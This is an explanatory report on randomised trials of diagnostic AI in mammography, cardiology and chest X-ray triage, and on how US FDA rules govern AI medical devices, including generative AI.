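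Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

The results came out in three stages. The first was a safety check on the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and it showed that radiologists using AI were not missing more cancers. The second stage covered cancers found at screening in the whole trial, and the third added interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

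| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports a 44.2% fall in radiologists' reading workload. That is close to the most this design could save, since replacing two readers with one for every woman would save 50%. The other rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not.

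### What non-inferiority means

Interval cancers were MASAI's main outcome. The researchers had decided in advance that reading with AI would be acceptable if it raised the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. This limit is the non-inferiority margin. The test compares it with the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates:

Ratio = 1.55 ÷ 1.76 = 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18)

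The upper end, 1.18, is below 1.20, so AI narrowly passed. Showing that AI was better than double reading would have required an upper end below 1.00.

There were 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women with double reading. With AI, the trial's results are compatible with a rate of about 114 to 208, so AI may have prevented up to about 60 of these cancers or added up to about 30. The non-inferiority margin allowed up to 211.

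This kind of test suits a tool meant to save labour. Halving the radiologists' work is already a benefit, and the remaining question is whether women are worse off as a result. Requiring proof of fewer interval cancers would have made the trial impractically large. By the sample-size formula used above for the Kenyan trial, it would have needed about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000.

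The margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable in return for saving labour. Some people would think 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women too many, and no statistical test can show that they are wrong. The labour argument also fails where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, because there is no second reading to save. Such a clinic would buy AI to find more cancer, and would need evidence that finding more helps. AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a single-reading programme, found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without it, but it was not randomised, and detection is a weaker outcome than interval cancers.

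Other labour-saving AI tools have passed less demanding tests. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI was non-inferior for the number of cancers found. The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial tested AI that drafts reports on heart ultrasound scans. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) reports that the drafts were non-inferior to human ones, and that the cardiologists who checked them could not tell which were which. MASAI is more convincing because, unlike these two studies, its results cover disease that turned up later.

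### Why finding more cancer is not enough

Some cancers would never cause symptoms, either because they grow too slowly or because the patient dies of something else first. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. The patient may have surgery and radiotherapy without benefit, and will probably believe that screening saved their life, since nobody can tell which cancers were harmless. An AI tool that finds more cancers may be finding more of these harmless ones.

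Sensitivity has the same weakness. In a screening trial, the true positives are the cancers found at screening and the false negatives are the interval cancers, so sensitivity with AI was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If all the extra cancers AI found had been harmless, finding them would have prevented no interval cancers. Sensitivity would then have been 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%, which is still more than four points higher than without AI, even though the extra detections would have helped no one.

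Interval cancers are a better measure because most are found when a woman notices a symptom, so few are harmless. They also tend to grow faster than cancers found at screening. If AI catches dangerous cancers earlier, fewer cancers should appear between screenings.

In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening than double reading did, but the AI group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the other 1.2 would presumably have been found at a later screening or never found at all. Researchers could learn which by following both groups through more screening rounds. The difference in total cancers found would shrink if AI had mostly found them earlier, while a lasting difference would suggest overdiagnosis.

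The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a real benefit. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. But small invasive cancers can also grow slowly, so the position paper is too confident.

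The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Of these, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 were larger than 2 cm or more advanced, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively and do not claim that the differences are more than chance.

Even a clear fall in interval cancers would be a surrogate outcome. A woman whose cancer is found at screening instead of a year later may live longer, or she may have the same treatment and the same result. MASAI has no results on deaths from breast cancer, which are rarer than interval cancers and can take a decade or more to occur. A larger trial, EDITH, has begun recruiting in England and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest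 AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives the trial's length as three years, which is probably too short to learn much about deaths.

Software updates also make trial results harder to interpret. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update seems to be an improvement, but perhaps not for interval cancers, which matter most.

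AI can also be used to choose women for a further test. The ScreenTrustMRI trial used AI to identify women at high risk whose mammograms looked clear. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who then had magnetic resonance imaging had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who didn't. Since AI had selected the women in both groups, the comparison is evidence for the extra scan, but it can't show that AI chooses better than other criteria would, such as breast density or family history.

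### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

MASAI built the software into a screening programme, so the software analysed every mammogram in the AI group. TRICORDER, a British trial, gave family doctors a new device and let them decide when to use it.

The device is a stethoscope that records heart sounds and a brief electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Its software checks for a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease. The device had done reasonably well in earlier tests. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* cites a study in which an ECG stethoscope had an AUC of 0.85 for detecting a weakly pumping heart.

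*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 205 practices with about 1.55 million patients. Doctors at 96 practices received the stethoscope and training, and the others carried on as usual. After 12 months, the device had not measurably increased new heart failure diagnoses. The rate in the stethoscope group was 0.94 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

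Doctors had hardly used the AI stethoscope. They recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 patients, so they used it on at most 1.8% of those patients. By the end of the year, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it only occasionally, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Kelshiker blamed the extra steps it added to appointments and its poor connection to the electronic record. Doctors may also have lost patience with false alarms, since two-thirds of the patients it flagged for heart failure did not have the condition.

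The device may also have been less accurate in these practices than in earlier tests. In a comment on StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), Florian Klinglmueller wrote that the paper's figures put the device's sensitivity at only 20% to 40%, and that he could not find how the researchers had established who was really ill. If he is right, better software integration would have solved only part of the problem.

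### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Many people first heard that the trial was a success. In August 2025, the researchers presented early results at a conference, and the *Guardian* reported that patients examined with the stethoscope were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. The two results from this trial differ because the researchers compared different groups of patients.

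An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone in the group assigned the tool with everyone in the control group, whether or not anyone used the tool. The 0.94 is an intention-to-treat result. A per-protocol analysis counts only the patients for whom staff used the tool as planned. In TRICORDER, it gave these ratios:

| Diagnosis | Per-protocol ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
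| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

Judging a device by the patients who were examined with it can mislead, because doctors choose those patients, and they choose the ones who already seem ill. In an invented example, the device has no effect, and each trial group has 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom are breathless. In both groups, doctors diagnose heart failure in 100 of the breathless patients and 90 of the others. In the group with the device, they use it on 500 of the breathless patients, 50 of whom have heart failure.

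| Analysis | Device group | Control group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 1.0 |
| Per-protocol, without matching | 50 of 500 (10%) | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 5.3 |

The TRICORDER researchers tried to avoid this by choosing control patients who resembled the examined ones. But they could match patients only on recorded information, which often leaves out a doctor's hunch that someone looks unwell. They could also trace the records of only about half the patients examined. Thomas Lumley, the biostatistician who wrote the StatsChat article, concluded that the difference might be real but the evidence for it was no longer randomised.

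The main result is another reason to think 2.33 is too high. If doctors examined 1.8% of patients, and those patients had only an average risk of heart failure, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would raise the total by about 2.4%. The patients examined were older and more often had high blood pressure than the others, so the total should have risen by more. But the main result's confidence interval ends at a 2% rise. A smaller benefit for the patients examined is still quite possible.

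A health service deciding whether to buy thousands of stethoscopes needs the intention-to-treat result, because its doctors will probably underuse them too. The results when doctors use the device matter more to an engineer deciding whether it is worth improving.

In a non-inferiority trial, intention-to-treat analysis can make an AI tool look better than it is. If the MASAI radiologists had ignored the AI and double-read every mammogram, the two groups would have had similar results and the AI would have been judged non-inferior. The large fall in workload rules that out for MASAI, but a trial without such evidence that the tool was used should report both intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses.

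### Faster chest X-ray reports, no faster diagnosis

Staff can use a tool as intended and still not help patients if the rest of the patients' care stays the same. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, a trial at five English hospital trusts that covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. On randomly chosen days, software called qXR moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. On other days it did not, but radiologists could see its marks on the images every day.

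| Median time from X-ray | With AI priority | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. A saving of 13 hours is small when a diagnosis takes about 1,100 hours. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, which explains the long median wait, but the wait was also the same (8 days) among scans done within two weeks. Under English guidance, a CT scan should follow a suspicious X-ray within 72 hours. Only 477 of the 13,347 scans met that limit, and Woznitza and colleagues suggest that hospitals lacked the scanners and staff to go faster.

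An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used no AI and did much better. Radiographers reported each X-ray immediately and could send the patient straight for a CT scan. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022) attributes this to the quicker scans. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that the wait after the report was the main cause of delay.

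LungIMPACT did not require hospitals to act on the AI's flags at once. Woznitza and colleagues considered requiring this but decided against it, because they could not then have separated the effect of AI from that of the new procedure. They cite two British studies that had this problem. Both found shorter waits after hospitals introduced AI, but the hospitals had reorganised their services at the same time.

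LungIMPACT tested only the use of AI to order the queue, so AI may still help radiologists notice cancers. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal and the AI marked as abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both had found abnormal. Some of the 53 might have been diagnosed months earlier if radiologists had acted on the AI's mark. But the AI also raised thousands of false alarms, and the researchers know of only a few cases in which the radiologist had clearly made a mistake.

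### Heart alerts and deaths

ECG software has produced the best evidence that diagnostic AI can save lives. The first randomised trial, completed in 2021, involved 22,641 patients in primary care. Doctors with the AI diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% for doctors without it. Doctors with the AI did not order significantly more heart ultrasound scans, so they seem to have chosen better whom to scan. Effective drugs exist for this condition, so the extra diagnoses probably helped patients, but the trial did not measure whether they did.

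*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a later trial that measured deaths at two hospitals in Taiwan. Software read the ECGs of 15,965 hospital patients and estimated each one's risk of dying. For half the patients, chosen at random, it sent the physician a report and a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

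Such a result is rare. Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 medical AI trials he had recently reviewed had deaths as the main outcome. This trial could measure an effect on deaths because its patients were at high risk of dying. When more than 4% of patients die within three months, 16,000 are enough to detect a modest improvement, but a screening trial of that size would have almost no chance of detecting one.

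Almost all the benefit was in patients whose ECGs the software rated as high risk. Their hazard ratio was 0.69, and they received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. One of the researchers said in the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that the alert helped most when a patient did not look very ill, because physicians would have treated an obvious emergency anyway.

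How the alert worked is less clear. By Topol's figures, there were about 7 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. Deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which accounts for only about 2 of the 7. The alert may have acted more as a general warning to watch a patient closely than as a diagnosis of heart trouble. The same 39 physicians treated patients in both groups, so contamination like that in the Kenyan trial could have made the benefit look smaller than it was. Or the physicians could have given alerted patients intensive care beds that control patients would otherwise have had, which would make the benefit look larger.

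The confidence interval also comes very close to no effect, and another trial of ECG software in hospital patients found no effect on deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that 4.3% of patients died with AI and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). That software was looking for a weakly pumping heart instead of predicting death, and physicians who received its results ordered no more heart ultrasound scans than physicians who did not (17.1% of patients against 17.3%). If the results did not change how physicians treated patients, they are unlikely to have affected survival. The two trials therefore don't contradict each other, but the Taiwanese result needs repeating with the same alert in other hospitals.

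## What United States regulators ask for

A company rarely needs a randomised trial like these to sell diagnostic software in the United States, and for some software it needs no evidence. The FDA can demand evidence only for medical devices, and Congress has excluded certain software from that category.

### Which software counts as a device

American law defines a device mainly by its intended use, meaning the maker's statement of who should use the tool, on which patients and for which decision. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A general-purpose chatbot that people happen to ask about chest pain may therefore not count as a device, while the same model sold to find the cause of chest pain would.

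In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To qualify, a function must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
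2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software.

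Software that analyzes scans, including an LLM, fails the first criterion no matter how well its output is explained. An LLM that analyzes the radiologist's written report instead may pass.

A chatbot for patients fails the third criterion, because a patient is not a health care professional. The FDA doesn't always review such a chatbot, though. The maker may not intend a medical use, or the FDA may consider the function low-risk and choose not to enforce the rules (enforcement discretion). The January guidance did not change the agency's policies on software for patients and caregivers.

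An LLM that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from typed notes has the best chance of meeting all four criteria. The last is the hardest to meet because, although a doctor can check a guideline the LLM cites or a finding it picked out of the notes, the reasoning it writes down isn't necessarily how it reached its answer. The criterion also concerns what the maker intends the doctor to be able to do, and doesn't require a study of whether doctors do it. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses with short reasons still followed most of the wrong advice.

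In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that a clinician making an urgent decision has too little time to review the basis for a warning, and it listed sepsis alerts among the functions it regards as devices. But the first version of Epic's sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance, so the agency's reading of the law doesn't reliably predict what hospitals use.

The FDA looks at each function of a product separately, so the exclusion can cover one function and not another. Google's AMIE gave patients in Boston possible diagnoses to discuss and gave their doctors a summary. If Google sold it, the summary might qualify for the exclusion, but the part that patients chat with could not.

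### What changed in January 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, a tool could meet the third criterion if it offered a doctor several options, but not if it gave a single specific diagnosis or treatment. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the tool meets the other criteria.

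The FDA can withdraw this concession without an act of Congress, because it changes only how the agency enforces the law. A maker that believes its tool qualifies doesn't have to submit anything, so the maker decides, at least at first, whether only one option is appropriate.

The little evidence available doesn't support the old preference for lists, though its aim of keeping the doctor thinking was sensible. In Spitzer's study, radiologists followed wrong advice far less often when they saw a single diagnosis than when they saw a list. The study's 20 cases are too few to recommend single answers, but the result is a reason to doubt that lists protect patients.

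The maker of a tool that meets all four criteria doesn't have to give the FDA evidence before selling it (premarket evidence) or report harm to patients afterwards. A hospital that wants to know whether such a tool works must ask the maker for studies or run its own.

As a result, the evidence a maker must provide depends heavily on what the software reads and who uses it, and less on how much harm a mistake could do. An LLM that misses meningitis in a doctor's notes could kill a patient, just as an image reader that misses a tumour could. Congress treats them differently because the doctor can check the notes. The experiments with GPT-4 suggest that doctors catch some errors this way, but far from all.

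### Three routes to the market

Software that counts as a device usually reaches the market by one of three routes. The shares in the table come from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 AI devices that the FDA listed up to 2023.

| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show | Share of AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
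| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one | 96.7% |
| De Novo | The risk is low or moderate, but nothing similar exists | The device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right | 2.9% |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | The device is reasonably safe and effective, normally with clinical studies | 0.4% |

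In a 510(k) application, the maker names an older product, the predicate, with the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker has to show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety questions and that the new device performs as well as the predicate. For software that reads medical images, this usually means testing it by itself on past scans. If the software helps a radiologist find or judge abnormalities, the maker often adds a reader study, as the makers of RevealAI-Lung and eyonis LCS did.

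The weakness of this route is that equivalence to a predicate doesn't show that a device helps patients if nobody ever showed that the predicate did. Small losses could also build up. If each new product may have an AUC up to 0.02 below its predicate's, then after five generations a product's AUC could be 0.10 below the original's, even though every comparison was acceptable. This is a hypothetical worst case, and newer software is usually better than what it replaces, but a comparison with one predicate can't rule out such a decline.

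A 510(k) can involve a clinical study. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device and sets conditions, called special controls, for later devices in that category. These conditions can include clinical testing. Premarket approval is the most demanding route, but it does not guarantee benefit. The computer-aided detection software that failed to help radiologists find breast cancer had gone through premarket approval in 1998.

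### IDx-DR, a prospective trial before authorisation

The best-known AI device to come through the De Novo route is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No doctor looks at the photographs first, so nobody can catch a mistake before the software gives its result.

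Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues published the main trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten primary care sites in the United States. The clinics' own staff took the photographs after brief training, and the company stopped changing the software before the trial began. For the reference standard, specialist photographers took wider images of the same eyes and scanned the retina's layers, and an independent reading centre graded the images and scans.

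In advance, the researchers set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 |

The sensitivity was 87.4% and the specificity was 89.5%. With 198 ill patients, the true sensitivity could be from about 82% to 91%, so it might fall slightly short of the target.

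About 73% of the people the software flagged had the disease. But nearly a quarter of the participants had it, partly because the researchers sought patients with poorly controlled diabetes. In a clinic where one patient in ten had the disease, about 48% of the people flagged would have it. That rate is acceptable when a false alarm leads to an eye examination, which doctors recommend for people with diabetes anyway.

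This trial covered much more of the path from the software's output to patient benefit than a test on past photographs would have. It showed that ordinary staff could take usable pictures and that the software was accurate on the patients it was meant for. It did not show that patients who were referred went to the specialist, or that fewer of them lost their sight. Because effective treatment exists, it is fairly safe to assume that seeing a specialist would help prevent sight loss. It is less safe to assume that patients would go, since many never attend a referral.

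IDx-DR then became a predicate, the existing device against which EyeArt, a rival system, was compared to win 510(k) clearance in 2020. EyeArt also had its own prospective trial. In this category at least, the next device had to meet the same standard as the first.

### How many authorised devices have good trials

Few makers have produced anything similar. The FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The newest count of the trials behind such devices is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), which covers devices authorised up to 5 December 2025.

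| | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on the public register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial's main outcome was patients' health or daily life | 3 | 0.2% |

The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but the paper's own breakdown lists four as retrospective, which leaves 30 devices with prospective trials, or 2.2% of all devices. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 trials, and nine trials had fewer than 100 participants. Radiology, by far the largest field, had trials for only three of its 1,059 devices.

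These figures undercount the existing evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial that began after clearance or that the summary didn't link to. They could easily have missed a study like MASAI, which researchers in Sweden ran independently of any American application. The figure of 12 publications is narrower still, because it includes only papers that came out of the linked trials. Antonissen and colleagues searched the literature directly and found peer-reviewed papers for about two-thirds of the image readers on sale in Europe.

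The count is better evidence of what a hospital considering buying a device can learn from the FDA's public record. The earlier review of 691 devices had similar findings. Only 53% of the FDA summaries gave details of a study's design, and six described a randomised trial (0.9% of all the devices). Where the summary stated how the maker had collected the data, 83% of the studies were retrospective. The median study had 300 participants or samples, and only 31 summaries described the patients' demographic characteristics.

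The FDA's reviewers may have seen data that a short summary leaves out, so these omissions don't prove that the agency cleared devices without examining that data. But they do prevent a hospital from finding out whether the patients in the study resembled its own, and the experience with the Epic sepsis model suggests that hospitals need to know this.

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to run large trials. Investors in a young company care about clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it improves patients' health, so a large trial is a risk with little reward. They contrast this with new drugs, which need clinical trials before approval. The comparison is a little unfair to software that only measures or sorts, since measurements don't act directly on the body as drugs do. It is fairer for software like IDx-DR that decides the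 patient's next step.

### Recalls

If clearance lets weak products through, some will probably be recalled later. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. A recall doesn't always take a product off the market, and for software it may just mean an update.

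| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

In these raw figures, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled. Other differences between the devices may explain much of that gap. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and a hardware fault such as a bad cable can lead to a recall whether or not anyone tested the algorithm on patients.

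Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences. They estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study (range 1.6% to 16.8%) and a 3.7% chance if it had one (range 1.2% to 12.7%). These ranges are wide, so the result is consistent with clinical testing preventing some recalls but also with it having no effect.

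The most common reason for recall was a problem with how people used the device (12 devices), followed by faults in running the software (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). Testing the software alone on stored images could catch wrong or unexpected output, but would almost certainly miss problems with how people use the device.

Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an earlier study that examined 950 devices and linked 6% of them to recalls, nearly half within a year of clearance. The early recalls suggest that some faults could have been found before launch. But a low recall rate is weak evidence that a diagnostic tool is accurate, because a missed diagnosis is harder to notice than a broken pump. If software misses a small tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and a year later nobody may connect the cancer with the software.

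### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

These routes suit software with one narrow task, such as finding nodules on a lung scan. Generative AI, which includes LLMs, can answer almost any question and may word its answer differently each time. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate devices that use generative AI.

The FDA says on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence device makers will need. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

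The paper would rate the risk of each function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four steps:

- information that doesn't direct anyone to do anything
- information that directs an action
- action under supervision
- fully autonomous action.

The second axis covers the context and severity of the function's output, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Explaining what a blood test measures would rank low on both axes. Advising someone with chest pain to stay at home would rank much higher. Nolla's acne system in Utah would move along the first axis during its pilot, from supervised to nearly autonomous prescribing, but stay fairly low on the second.

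Conversations are difficult to place on such a scheme because the kind of question can change partway through. A patient may first ask what a migraine is and later ask whether to go to hospital. The FDA is considering whether to assess risk over realistic whole conversations, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. The agency also asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes a chatbot's advice any less directive. The experiment by Bean and colleagues supports testing whole conversations, since people often left out symptoms that the model needed.

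For premarket evidence, the paper proposes to assess competency, an idea it borrows from the way hospitals and licensing bodies check clinicians, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The assessment would have two parts:

1. **Benchmarking:** the maker tests the device on a set of tasks that represent its intended use.
2. **Clinical confirmation:** the maker checks that the device also performs as intended in clinical conditions.

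Starting with a benchmark makes sense because it can cheaply cover thousands of situations, including emergencies too rare to turn up in a small study, and a model that fails can be rejected before it is used with patients. But the comparison with doctors is imperfect. An exam is a reasonable check on a doctor partly because the doctor has also spent years treating patients under supervision. A doctor who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly also tell when a patient has misunderstood a question, but Bean's experiment showed that the first ability is poor evidence of the second in an LLM.

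Much therefore depends on how demanding the second part is. If a maker could satisfy it with a few dozen supervised chats, those chats would reveal workflow faults and frequent errors but few other problems. If it required a comparison with ordinary care, it could also show whether the tool improves decisions. The paper leaves this question open and asks for views on it.

Many makers also build their devices on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates, and they may not know what changed in an update. AMIE's own developers replaced its underlying model halfway through the Boston study, but a device maker that rents a model may have less choice about the timing. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) discusses the device master file, a confidential file in which a supplier can give the FDA technical details without showing them to its customers.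 If the supplier were willing to file one, reviewers could look at the foundation model directly.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer postmarket monitoring, once the product is in use. Such monitoring can reveal rarer harms because it can cover more patients. If a study of 300 patients, the median size in the FDA's summaries, finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 patients, which is a lot for a premarket study, but a popular tool might be used on that many in a few weeks. Monitoring only helps if someone detects the harm, and missed diagnoses are among the hardest harms to detect.

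Covington points out that the paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices. An LLM that advises doctors based on their notes could fall outside the FDA's scheme.

More than 500 comments have arrived. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the FDA listed a draft guidance on generative AI among its priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency also plans to finish its January 2025 draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. Until then, a generative AI device has to use the same three routes as any other.

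The FDA has given breakthrough designation to a few generative AI tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft the report, according to MedTech Dive. The designation gives a maker more contact with the agency's reviewers and priority in review, but it doesn't allow the maker to sell the tool.

### A pilot that lets devices reach patients first

One programme already lets a few makers offer their devices before authorisation. FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), a notice in the government's official journal, set it up in December 2025. The programme covers digital health devices in general, including those that use generative AI, though news reports in September 2026 presented it as an opening for generative AI.

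TEMPO works together with ACCESS, a new Medicare payment scheme that pays for managing chronic disease and ties the payments to patients' results. A maker can ask the FDA not to enforce certain rules while clinics in that scheme use its device. These may include the need for premarket authorisation and the usual rules on research, even those on informed consent and ethics committees. To qualify:

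- The maker must be based in the United States.
- The product must be a device meant for use alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises.
- It must be intended to improve the outcomes of patients with certain conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, chronic muscle or joint pain, depression and anxiety.
- It must not have the potential to put patients at serious risk.

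The FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers in each of four disease areas. The relief applies only within ACCESS. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a maker that offers the device elsewhere for the same purpose still needs authorisation. The product should also be close to ready for use.

Before admitting a maker, the FDA looks for data showing that its device is adequately safe and works as designed, and for reasons to expect that it could benefit patients. This last requirement is much weaker than having to show that the device does benefit them. The FDA also looks for a plan to limit risks, goals for patient outcomes, a statistical plan and a date for a marketing application.

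Makers in the pilot have to collect data on how their devices perform in ordinary care and share that data with the FDA. In its notice, the FDA suggests interim reports, perhaps every six months, on harm to patients, new risks and progress. Each maker should then use the data to apply for authorisation by one of the normal routes. The FDA warns that it may want further evidence at that point, and that taking part in the pilot doesn't predict its decision.

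Patients get some protection on the Medicare side, where clinics that use a TEMPO device must obtain "enhanced consent", according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. This matters because FDA has not evaluated whether the chosen devices are effective for the use in the pilot, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026).

By 21 August, the FDA had selected four makers, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Limbic's product uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, SonderMind has an app for depression and anxiety, and Cadence's software helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs. Only Dexcom's glucose monitoring programme has a clearly diagnostic purpose. It is meant to aid screening for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, as well as help patients manage their condition.

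The value of the screening data will depend on who gets a confirming blood test. If only the people whom Dexcom's programme flags get one, nobody will know how many cases it missed.

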